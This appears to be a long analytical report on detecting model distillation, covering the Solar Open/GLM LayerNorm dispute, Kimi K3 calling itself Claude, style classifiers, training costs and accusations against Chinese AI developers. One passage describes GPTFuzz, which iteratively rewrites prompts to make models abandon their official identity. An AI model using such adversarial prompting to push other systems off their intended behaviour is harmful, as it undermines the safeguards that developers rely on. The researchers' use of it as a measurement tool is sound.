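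The dispute produced no agreed finding, and Huawei conceded nothing. The Decoder reports that HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survives. South China Morning Post's *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags* notes that Alibaba owns the newspaper. Both models' weights were public, so anyone could repeat the measurement or try a better test without having to trust either side.

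### Solar Open and GLM

The South Korean company Upstage released Solar Open 100B, a model with 102 billion parameters, as part of a government project to develop home-grown AI. Upstage said it had built the model from scratch, according to Digital Today's *Upstage unveils in-house LLM Solar Open 100B as open source*. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the Korean AI company Sionic AI, claimed that Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Zhipu AI. The project was due to drop one of its five teams that month.

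KoreaTechDesk reported that Ko's main figure was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm parameters. These parameters belong to the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through a model within a steady range. Each layer has a list of weights, one for each number it multiplies.

A similarity of 96.8% would be overwhelming evidence for an ordinary weight matrix, but normalisation weights don't have a random start. Developers normally set them all to 1, so two unrelated models begin with identical lists. Training then moves the weights, but if they stay mostly positive, the cosine stays high. For two independent lists with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, it is about

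$$\cos(u,v)\approx\frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2}$$

With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.18, this comes to 0.969, so two unrelated models could produce Ko's figure.

Whether Solar Open and GLM did so depends on how widely their weights vary. One easy test is to shuffle one of the lists and measure the similarity again. If it stays near 97%, it came from the weights' common average and not from any match between individual weights. Another is to subtract each list's average before measuring, after which unrelated lists should score close to zero. The most convincing test is to measure several models that nobody suspects of copying. If they also score around 97%, the accusation loses its main support.

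It would also help to measure LayerNorm similarity between a model and a known descendant. Upstage has since released a possible example. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) states that the new model started from the weights of the first Solar Open. If that pair scored no higher than unrelated models, LayerNorm similarity would be useless as a lineage test.

Upstage responded by holding a public verification meeting in Seoul. It also had to explain its code. Digital Today reports that the company had used parts of an open-source Hugging Face codebase to make the model easier to run, which the licence allowed, and that it corrected the licence notice to credit the source. As with Pangu, the borrowed code was a separate issue from where the weights came from.

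### Students with their own weights

A student trained from scratch on a teacher's outputs starts from its own random weights, so comparing its weights with the teacher's should find no relationship between the two. Zhu and colleagues explicitly count two models as independent even when one was distilled from the other. The 3-billion-parameter student that learned from GPT-OSS-120B's answers started as the open model Qwen-2.5-3B, so their test should find a relationship with Qwen but not with GPT-OSS. Methods that use a student's weights to look for its teacher, such as the one Shi and colleagues tried on image models, have to compare the models' behaviour instead.

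It is less clear whether the training-order test would detect distillation. A teacher's text carries a faint trace of the order of the teacher's training data, so a student trained on enough of that text might inherit some of the trace. But all 41 models that Kuditipudi and colleagues tested had inherited weights. The trace was already hard to detect in the teacher's text, and it would probably be weaker in a student's.

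A developer accused of distillation could therefore publish its weights, invite anyone to run these tests, and pass them without cheating. Passing would clear it of copying the weights, but not of training on the other model's answers.

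## What released models reveal by their answers

Most outsiders have neither the teacher's logs nor a good earlier version of the suspect model, but they can ask the model questions, most obviously who made it.

### What Kimi K3 called itself

The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The White House accuses the company of building the model with distilled Claude answers. The news site The Insider reports that a screenshot of K3 calling itself Claude soon spread. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then asked K3 and other models about their identity to measure how often this happened. According to online discussions of his results, K3 called itself Claude in 7 of 48 answers, or about 15%.

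*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* (Berczi and Kim, 2026) reports that K3 called itself Claude in seven of 48 answers, while the Qwen and GPT models never did in 48 answers each. If K3 and Qwen had been equally likely to call themselves Claude, all seven answers would have come from K3 less than 1% of the time, so the difference is probably real. Its size is less certain, because with only 48 answers, K3's true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 27%. Most of the Claude answers also came from a single wording of the question, so a different mix of wordings would have given a different rate.

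Greenblatt also wrote the beginning of K3's answer and let the model continue. K3 then produced dated identifiers such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which real Claude models never produce when describing themselves.

Berczi and Kim ran their own test on 17 July. With no other instructions, K3 called itself Claude in 4 of 10 answers. Three days later it did so in none of 40, and they suspect Moonshot had changed something on its servers. An inspector who started on 20 July would have missed the behaviour. Published weights avoid this problem because anyone can run the same file again. Moonshot had promised to release K3's weights on 27 July.

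### Why a model may give the wrong name

In a survey described in the LessWrong post *Some models don't identify with their official name*, 36 of 102 models claimed to be a different language model on at least one prompt. If independent models do this at the same rate, and every distilled model does it, the likelihood ratio is 102/36, or about 2.8, which is the most it could be at that rate. It would raise a 20% suspicion of distillation to 41%. Some of the 36 may themselves be distilled, so the rate among independent models could be lower and the ratio higher. A model that repeatedly names one particular competitor is more unusual than one that gives a wrong name once.

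One of the 36, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified itself as ChatGPT in response to one Chinese prompt and as DeepSeek in response to another. Anyone who treats K3's answers as proof against Moonshot would also have to suspect Anthropic.

A model may give another model's name because of web text in its training data, not because of theft or distillation. According to another LessWrong post, *Who do LLMs self identify as*, nearly every model trained as an assistant after ChatGPT's release named OpenAI as its maker, because ChatGPT was the typical AI assistant in the training data. As more chatbots appeared online, the name a model gave came to depend on context. An AI's answer in Chinese is fairly likely to come from DeepSeek, which may be why Claude called itself DeepSeek in Chinese.

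A builder can also get another model's answers from a dataset. UltraChat, for example, is a public collection of dialogues that ChatGPT generated. A company can use it to train a model on ChatGPT's answers without sending OpenAI any requests.

The zero for Qwen looks like evidence against the web explanation, since Alibaba presumably trains on much of the same web as Moonshot. But builders also train their models to give the right name, and some do it more thoroughly than others. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, show how much difference the last stages of training can make. They used a program called GPTFuzz, which starts with 50 prompts meant to make a model drop its official identity and keeps rewriting the ones that work. Another model judged the replies. The table gives the share of attempts in which a model claimed to be some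 other known model, before and after its builder trained it to follow instructions:

| Model | Before instruction training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the earlier versions are more heavily distilled, but this seems wrong, because the later versions started from the earlier ones' weights and so had already learned from the same text. More likely, instruction training taught the Qwen models their name without removing the rest of what they had learned. Greenblatt's zero for Qwen may therefore be due more to careful final training than to a lack of Claude text in the earlier training data.

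Among the finished models Lee and colleagues tested, Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave false identities most often, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao almost never did. DeepSeek-V3 claimed to be another model in 25% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the researchers left out prompts that contained identity keywords, so the prompts may have suggested many of the names. The researchers also checked samples by hand and agreed with 96% to 100% of the judge's findings of a false identity. This shows that the judge read the replies correctly, but not that a false identity means distillation.

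General web text doesn't easily explain why Qwen-Max often mentioned Claude 3.5 Sonnet while the open Qwen 2.5 models mostly mentioned GPT. Alibaba released these models at about the same time, so web text should have affected them in roughly the same way. The difference probably comes from data that Alibaba chose for one but not the others, though it could have bought or downloaded that data.

### Telling the explanations apart

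A fairer test of the web explanation would compare base models, which have not yet been trained to give their official names. If K3's base model called itself Claude far more often than other base models of the same age, ordinary web text would be a poor explanation. However, few developers of the largest models release their base models.

What a model's name for itself reveals also depends on which other names its builder has trained it not to use. Greenblatt found that K3's hidden reasoning contained reminders not to claim OpenAI as its creator three times as often as reminders about Anthropic. Moonshot may have taken more care to train K3 not to call itself ChatGPT, a well-known embarrassment for open-weight models, than not to call itself Claude. If so, K3 calling itself Claude would be weaker evidence of distillation, as Berczi and Kim point out.

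The dated identifiers are better evidence than the name. Claude doesn't use them about itself in conversation, so a model wouldn't learn them from ordinary chat transcripts. They suggest that K3 trained on text labelled with the model that wrote it, such as records from Anthropic's programming interface. But programmers also write these identifiers into code that calls Claude, and much of that code is public. Commenters on Greenblatt's results said that K3 did this only with Claude's identifiers. If they are right, public code is a less likely source, because it also contains many of OpenAI's identifiers.

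None of this can distinguish training on a bought dataset from direct distillation, because the same answers produce the same student model. An inspector would need purchase records, or provider logs that match the training data.

A model that gives the right name may still have been trained on another model's outputs. A commenter on Berczi and Kim's post noted that a builder could replace "Claude" with its own model's name throughout the training data.

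### Recognising a model by its style

A model's style is harder to replace than a name because it appears throughout the model's writing. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 from each model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

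Much of the signal was in the choice of words. A classifier trained on answers with the punctuation removed and the words in random order still scored 88.9%. Classifiers also scored over 91% when trained on answers that GPT-4o mini had paraphrased or translated into Chinese, but only 58.1% when trained on summaries. A builder who has one model rewrite another's answers may therefore leave some of the original style in the training data, although Sun and colleagues didn't train any student models on rewritten text.

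Two experiments showed that student models inherit the style of their training data. In the first, fine-tuning a Llama and a Gemma base model on the same dataset, UltraChat, reduced a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart from 96.5% to 59.8%. In the second, two copies of a Qwen model were fine-tuned, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier told the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy.

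Sun and colleagues tested how such a classifier labels answers from a model it wasn't trained on. They added Microsoft's Phi-4 to the original five models, left out one model at a time, trained a classifier on the other five, and recorded which of them it attributed the missing model's answers to. It attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, and most of Claude's and Gemini's as well. If the classifier attributes most models' answers to ChatGPT, then getting the same result for a suspect model is only weak evidence that the suspect was distilled from ChatGPT.

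When GPT-4o was the missing model, the classifier attributed 55.9% of GPT-4o's answers to Phi-4, which Microsoft released months later and which therefore can't have taught GPT-4o. Such a result shows that two models write alike, but not which one influenced the other or whether both were influenced by a third source. The classifier also attributed 76.0% of DeepSeek-V3's answers to Phi-4. Microsoft had trained Phi-4 on a large amount of synthetic data, so Phi-4 and DeepSeek-V3 may have learned from the same earlier model.

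The 97.1% accuracy measures how well the classifier recognises models it has already seen, so it doesn't give an error rate for accusations of distillation.

Lee and colleagues used an AI judge to score how similar each model's answers were to those of GPT-4o's August 2024 version, on a scale from 1 to 5. An earlier GPT-4o scored 4.24, Qwen-Max 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74 and Llama 3.1 70B 3.63. The researchers interpreted the high scores for Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 as signs of distillation.

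The ranking depends on how one measures similarity. When Lee and colleagues counted shared two-word phrases, Phi-4 was closer to GPT-4o than OpenAI's earlier version of GPT-4o was, and DeepSeek-V3 fell from fourth place to seventh among the eleven models. To check their scale, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the evaluation data. Its score on one set of questions rose from 3.55 after one pass through the data to 4.22 after three. Imitation therefore raises the score, but good answers to the same question may also resemble each other without it, and nobody knows how an independent model as good as DeepSeek-V3 would score.

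### Kimi K3's style

If K3 learned mainly from Claude's answers, it should probably write like Claude as well as use its name. Berczi and Kim counted a few habits of phrasing in answers to questions that tempted the models to lie. They compared K3 with GLM 5.2, another Chinese model that has reportedly called itself Claude. The table gives the share of answers with each feature:

| Model | Opening such as "I want to be direct with you" | "I appreciate" | Em dash |
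|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| GLM 5.2 | 12% | 11% | 54% |
| GLM 5.2, told it is Claude | 42% | 61% | 93% |
| Kimi K3 | 11% | 21% | 95% |
| Kimi K3, told it is Claude | 11% | 23% | 92% |

Berczi and Kim found that K3 used Claude's typical opening about an eighth as often as Claude did, and used dashes about as often as GPT-5.2. Telling K3 that it was Claude hardly changed anything. They chose the phrases by hand and call this part of their study exploratory. Greenblatt's evidence is also mixed. He found that K3 describes its values much as Claude does, but that its hidden reasoning reads more like that of OpenAI's models.

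GLM's answers changed when researchers told it that it was Claude, but some of the changes exaggerated Claude's style. It wrote "I appreciate" in 61% of its answers, while the real Claude did so in 1%. GLM had apparently learned how people expect Claude to talk, which it could have done from the web. It also became franker about politics, giving uncensored answers to 85% of questions on topics restricted in China, up from 17% by default. But just describing its developer as a Western company raised the share to between 62% and 81%, so most of the change didn't require any special knowledge of Claude.

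K3 also almost never lied for a reward, like Claude, but the same was true of GPT-5.2. On personality questionnaires, K3 was statistically indistinguishable from Claude on seven of eight traits, and GLM matched Claude almost as well. Berczi and Kim conclude that Claude's self-image is present in these models' weights, but that this "is not proof of a distillation".

### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

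Rawat and colleagues avoid some of these problems by measuring how much better the suspect model predicts each candidate teacher's text than an earlier version of the model did. They applied this method to three models whose builders haven't disclosed a teacher, and described the results as a "preliminary exploration rather than evidence sufficient to support definitive conclusions".

The clearest result was for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, because Alibaba had released a preview version that could serve as the reference. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first on both sets of mathematics questions, well ahead of the next candidate. The dates also fit, since Alibaba released the preview in November 2024, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and QwQ-32B followed in March. R1's weights were public by then, so Alibaba could have generated answers with R1 on its own machines or used a dataset someone else had made with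 it.

For DeepSeek-R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. R1 also had a gap of 0.94 on the test for o1's unusual symbols, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 for students that the researchers had trained on o1's answers.

But Rawat and colleagues used a poor reference for R1. It was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller and older model that DeepSeek had not trained to follow instructions. In their controlled experiments, references without that training led them to identify the wrong teacher for one student. The size of the symbol gap also depends heavily on the reference. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the gap was 0.83 with the old GPT-2 XL as the reference and 0.32 with the smaller GPT-OSS model. The control models' gaps stayed below 0.04, but their references all came from the previous generation of their own family. Nobody has measured the gap for a model that never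 learned from o1 with a reference as distant as R1's, and it could be much larger than 0.04.

The research also has a conflict of interest. OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, employs one author and helped fund the work. The code is public, so other researchers can repeat the measurement.

R1 and the QwQ preview were the top candidates for GPT-OSS, which has no suitable reference. Rawat and colleagues included GPT-OSS mainly to show what happens in that case. OpenAI's o1 ranked low, although OpenAI also makes GPT-OSS and could have trained one on the other without anyone's permission. The low rank doesn't rule that out, because OpenAI shows customers only summaries of o1's reasoning, so an inspector can't score the text that GPT-OSS would have learned from. R1 and the QwQ preview show their full reasoning, which gives them an advantage in the ranking. The same bias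 may have lowered o1's rank among the candidates for R1.

### Which teacher?

Suppose the suspicions about these models are correct, and R1 learned from o1 while QwQ-32B learned from R1. A test that identified R1 as QwQ's teacher would be right. A test that identified o1 would also be partly right, because some of what QwQ learned would have come from OpenAI, even if Alibaba had never sent OpenAI a request. Which answer is more useful depends on whether the inspector wants to know whose text the builder used or where the ability originated.

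Adhikesaven and colleagues' audit showed that chains like this are common even among models whose builders disclose their sources. So many models and datasets draw on Qwen that traces of it in a new model could have arrived by many routes. Adding more candidate sources to the list doesn't necessarily help, because models in the same chain write alike, which narrows the gap between the top two candidates.

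Some student models also learn from several models at once. Rawat and colleagues also tested X-Coder, a programming model trained on answers from several reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The questions came from OpenAI's o3-mini, but their method would miss this because it scores only answers.

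## What capability gains, training cost and timing can show

Some accusations of distillation rest on timing and cost rather than on a model's answers. The accusers argue that a Chinese developer must have copied because its model matched an American one so soon and cost so little. Analysts reason similarly when they ask how a state could build a warhead it never tested. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, argues from timing. Since early 2025 the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by a few months, and Mahmood thinks a repeated cycle of distilling and releasing explains this better than independent innovation does.

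The odds calculation depends mainly on how often a developer without a teacher model would do as well. If 90% of distillers and 60% of other developers would, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises a 20% probability of distillation only to 27%.

### The size of the gap

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the method. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. A statistical fit finds the values that best predict all the known scores, roughly as

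$$\text{score}_{m,b}\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, read the gap between the best American and Chinese models off Epoch's chart. Its October 2026 figures are roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 9 in November 2025. In a later comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has 163 points and Kimi K3 has 158, a gap of 5. scaling01 estimated K3 at 155.5 from early benchmark results and put Fable 5 at 160, a gap of 4.5.

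The smallest gap is within the margin of error. Epoch AI gives o1, then the best American model, 142.7 points with a 90% range of 140.9 to 143.7, which overlaps with R1's range of 136.9 to 141.2. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 3 points correspond to about two and a half months and 9 points to about eight. This conversion is rough, since Epoch AI also reports that in 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months, while at that rate 8 points would correspond to about seven months.

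Other measures give quite different gaps. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind, while it matched models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. By scaling01's estimates, K3 is about a month and a half behind on an index from the company Artificial Analysis and about five months behind on the ECI.

The gap also tripled between January and November 2025, while Chinese distillation was, by Mahmood's account, growing in scale and sophistication. If distillation were the main influence on the gap, the gap should have narrowed, unless American developers sped up even more. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark data alone cannot separate domestic progress from gains due to distillation.

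### A steady lag without a teacher

Two developers can stay the same number of months apart without either copying the other. Suppose a model's capability depends on effective compute, meaning the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, and that the leader's effective compute grows $G$-fold each year. A follower with $1/r$ as much reaches the leader's present level after

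$$L=\frac{\ln r}{\ln G}\ \text{years}$$

If $G$ and $r$ are both 10, the lag is one year and stays there as long as the ratio stays at 10. If the follower then becomes three times as efficient relative to the leader, the ratio drops to 3.3 and the lag to about six months. The lag is the same whether the efficiency gain came from a teacher's answers or from a better design.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) leans slightly towards the explanation that doesn't involve a change in distillation. It guesses that the capability gap has stayed similar because the compute gap has. The lag Mahmood calls "consistent" also covers a short period. According to Epoch AI, it averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025 but ranged from four to 14 months.

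### Compute, staff, methods and data

Anyone who concludes that a developer must have copied is assuming that its own resources were too small to build the model independently. Chinese developers do have less compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. But compute predicts capability poorly. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, an American company, used nearly 90 times as much compute to train Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for R1, yet the two models have almost the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Outsiders may also undercount Chinese compute, because developers smuggle chips and use foreign hardware remotely, as the think tank CNAS describes in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). An inspector could check purchase records, data-centre leases and electricity use.

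It is harder to judge from outside whether the staff were good enough. Epoch AI thinks the richest laboratories probably have the best researchers, but it credits DeepSeek's researchers with original algorithms. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn about $100,000 to $200,000 a year, compared with about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic, so lower pay explains some of the low cost. Employment records and internal experiment logs would show who developed a method and when. They might also show that someone brought the method from a previous employer, which could be theft but would not be distillation.

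Developers can also catch up by reading what others publish. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90, and seems to have needed about half as much computation. If a developer claims to have relied on published methods, an inspector could test the claim by using those methods to train a smaller model on data of known origin.

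The last assumption is that the developer couldn't have obtained good training data without a teacher. Beren (2026) disagrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, because American laboratories buy worked solutions by human experts from companies such as Scale and Mercor, and Beren sees no reason why China's experts couldn't supply the same. In Beren's view, developers distil because it is cheaper and easier. This opinion is informed but not neutral, since Beren's own company, Zyphra, also distils. A developer's contracts with data suppliers and its data files would show what it used.

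### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known cost figure in this debate comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 is the model from which DeepSeek developed R1. The report counts the hours that Nvidia H800 processors spent on three stages and multiplies them by an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

| Stage | Processor-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
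| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The total is the cost of one successful training run. It excludes staff, data, buying the processors, earlier experiments, and the training that turned V3 into R1. Epoch AI says experiments account for most of the compute spending at AI laboratories.

Within those limits, the number is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million processor-hours from the model's size and a standard rule for how much text to train on. Anyone can check the size in the published weights, but outsiders must rely on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of text.

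V3's design also explains why its training took so few processor-hours. Meta spent 30.84 million on Llama 3.1 405B, a model that performs no better, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is 11 times as many as V3 took, and on a better chip. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token, while Llama uses all 405 billion of its weights, about 11 times as many. If the two models trained on similar amounts of text, the design accounts for nearly the whole difference in processor-hours. It doesn't explain how V3 got such good results from so little computation, and a teacher model could still have helped with that.

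Knowing the missing costs would not show whether a model had a teacher, because text from a teacher is cheap. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into smaller models. At $4.50 per million output tokens, the price CAISI lists for GPT-5.4 mini, that much text would cost $18,000, or 0.3% of the $5.6 million. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, by Epoch AI's rough estimate. That many tokens would cost $450,000 at the same price, though Claude itself would cost more. The omitted research could have cost far more than either amount, with or without distillation.

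A teacher's real value to the builder is the work it saves, which never appears in the accounts. For DeepSeek's V3, the saving in the final run was probably small. MiniMax spent about 258,000 processor-hours on reinforcement learning for its M1 model, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). If a teacher had spared DeepSeek a stage of that length, training V3 without the teacher would have cost only 9% more. The savings in earlier experiments could be much larger, but we can't estimate them without knowing which experiments DeepSeek would otherwise have run.

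### How much ability distillation transfers

Early evidence suggested that imitation transferred little capability. Gudibande and colleagues, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), found that open models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style and followed instructions better, but did not close the gap in factual accuracy, programming or problem solving. Human raters often failed to notice this gap. The researchers concluded that a company could protect its lead by building a stronger base model.

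Two years later, the s1 model nearly doubled its score on a mathematics competition after training on 1,000 of Gemini's answers. It started from a much better base model, and Gemini's answers came with reasoning traces. Traces also made a large difference in *The Distillation Game* (2026), which trained Llama-3.2-3B on answers from three commercial models:

| Training data | School-level problems (GSM8K) | Harder problems (MATH) |
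|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The jump on GSM8K probably overstates how much mathematics the student learned. A Qwen model of the same size scored 75.8% on that test before Rawat and colleagues distilled anything into it, so the Llama model's starting score of below 1% suggests that it often failed to give its answer in a form the grader accepted. On the harder problems, training on traces added only one to five points over training on final answers alone.

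Distillation may also help capable students less. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports the change in score for students of four sizes:

| Student's weights | Olympiad mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | +4.30 points | +3.66 points |
| 1.7 billion | +2.58 | +2.44 |
| 4 billion | 0.00 | +1.83 |
| 8 billion | −1.03 | +0.61 |

The 4-billion-weight model had solved only 48% of the mathematics problems before distillation, so it had room to improve. But the programming test has just 164 problems, and the gains on it were six, four, three and one problems. Size can't be the only limit, since the s1 student had 32 billion weights and gained a great deal. A stronger teacher might have helped the larger students here. None of these experiments used a student anywhere near the size of K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights.

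How much a student seems to have learned also depends on the test. Epoch AI compares R1 with the Qwen students that DeepSeek distilled from it. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 83.9% on the MATH benchmark against R1's 97.3%, but only 28.9% on a harder competition against R1's 79.8%. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) warns against assuming that a student has kept the ability behind its teacher's main score just because it matches that score.

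Epoch AI tentatively guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation can make a developer's compute several times more effective across a broad range of skills, but not ten times. One of its examples is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of that project, so it contributed at most a sixfold gain.

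Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, thinks distillation's contribution is shrinking. He says in *How distillation is used today* that developers use a teacher's text mainly to start a new skill, then improve it with extensive reinforcement learning. He adds that the strongest models are often not the best teachers. Beren points out that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without example traces to start from. This worked, though less efficiently.

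### Skills and dates

If the provider's logs show which subjects a suspect asked about, an inspector can check whether its next model improved most in those subjects:

$$D=\left(S_q^{\text{after}}-S_q^{\text{before}}\right)-\left(S_u^{\text{after}}-S_u^{\text{before}}\right)$$

$S_q$ is the model's score in the subjects the requests covered, and $S_u$ is its score in the others. Suppose its programming score rises from 50 to 70 after thousands of programming requests, while its chemistry score rises from 50 to 55, so $D$ is 15. If $D$ averages 12 over the same period for models from developers nobody suspects, a teacher could explain only the remaining 3 points.

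That comparison matters because the Claude campaigns that SCSP describes reportedly targeted reasoning, coding and tool use, which almost every developer is trying to improve. An unexpected gain in an obscure subject would be better evidence if that subject also appeared in the logs.

K3's skills are uneven. It ranks first for building web pages, ahead of Fable 5, but solves only about 39% of FrontierMath's hardest problems, where some American models come close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. The British and American government institutes, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached 28.5.

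The weakness in hacking would be expected in a student model whose teacher refused to answer questions about it. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, which customers can't do. But a developer that never trained its model on hacking would get the same result without a teacher. K3's lead in web pages is hard to explain by imitation alone, because it beats every model that could have taught it.

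A drop in a model's score on unfamiliar tests is also ambiguous evidence of distillation. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on a well-known programming benchmark and 44% on a private one, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79% and 60%. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini dropped as sharply as that of DeepSeek's model, from 73% to 41%. Epoch AI treats OpenAI's mini models as distilled from its larger ones, so distillation might explain the drop, but it could equally be that a developer trained its model with the well-known tests in mind.

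A student's skill profile might be stronger evidence of which teacher it had. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained models with 0.6 billion weights to summarise and classify articles. The student of GPT-OSS-120B scored 66.3 on classification, compared with 55.3 and 57.8 for the students of two smaller teachers, but one of those students wrote better summaries. The GPT-OSS student also had extra synthetic training data, which may explain part of the difference.

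Dates are more useful for ruling a teacher out. Fable 5 came out only 37 days before K3, which Lambert considers too late for it to have had much effect. Earlier Claude models remain possible teachers.

Dating the start of distillation from a model's progress is much harder. scaling01 tried this and found that the leading Chinese developers had improved faster than the American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since August to October 2025. But catching up may be easier than leading, and the comparison used the two fastest-growing Chinese developers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, notes that K3's preliminary ECI score is exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, so that measure shows no sudden jump. Earlier distillation could already have raised the trend, however, so this doesn't clear Moonshot.

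### The delays of November 2026

The most direct way to find out how much a developer depends on a teacher model is to cut off its access to that model. Something like this may have happened to Z.AI, also known as Zhipu. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, says that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but fell behind. One person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

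According to the same report, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. This forecast is about chips and provides no information about distillation.

Access to chips also makes Z.AI's delay harder to interpret. On 19 November a US rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. The report appeared a week later, so the rule itself probably wasn't the main reason a model due in November wasn't ready, though data centres could have started turning Chinese customers away earlier. Z.AI had then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said the rule could push the release into 2027. GLM-5.5 is also about four times the size of the model behind GLM-5.4, which Z.AI released that week, and a project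 that large can run late for ordinary reasons.

Leaving those aside, the delay can be written as

$$\text{delay}=aT+bC+cTC$$

where $T$ is 1 if the developer has lost its teacher and $C$ is 1 if it has lost its overseas chips. The constants $a$ and $b$ are the delays that each loss would cause alone, and $c$ is any extra delay from losing both. A developer that has lost both reveals only the sum, $a+b+c$.

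Working without a teacher model probably adds some delay. A developer without one can have its own model attempt each problem many times and train it on the best attempts. Beren says this works but uses compute inefficiently, so a shortage of chips makes a teacher harder to replace.

Comparing developers doesn't easily separate the effect of losing Claude from the effect of the chip rule. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback, and a worse one for independent laboratories than for large technology companies. But large companies probably have more chips of their own, so the chip rule should produce the same pattern. A cleaner test would need a developer that lost access to Claude but could still rent as many chips as before.

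Even that would measure how much the developer's schedule depended on a teacher, not how much of its model's ability came from one. If GLM-5.5 arrives six months late and performs as well as Z.AI originally planned, the teacher would have saved Z.AI six months, but Z.AI would have shown it could reach the same level without one.

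## The accusations against Chinese AI developers and the evidence behind them

American companies and officials have accused at least six Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. An accusing company can rely on its own logs, and a government may also have intelligence, but outsiders can see neither. The table lists the main accusations, the evidence behind each, and what outsiders can check.

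| Date | Accuser and accused | Evidence | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI on DeepSeek | Provider logs | Release dates |
| February 2026 | OpenAI on DeepSeek | Provider logs | Nothing at the time, since it concerned an unreleased model |
| February 2026 | Anthropic on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Provider logs | Release dates |
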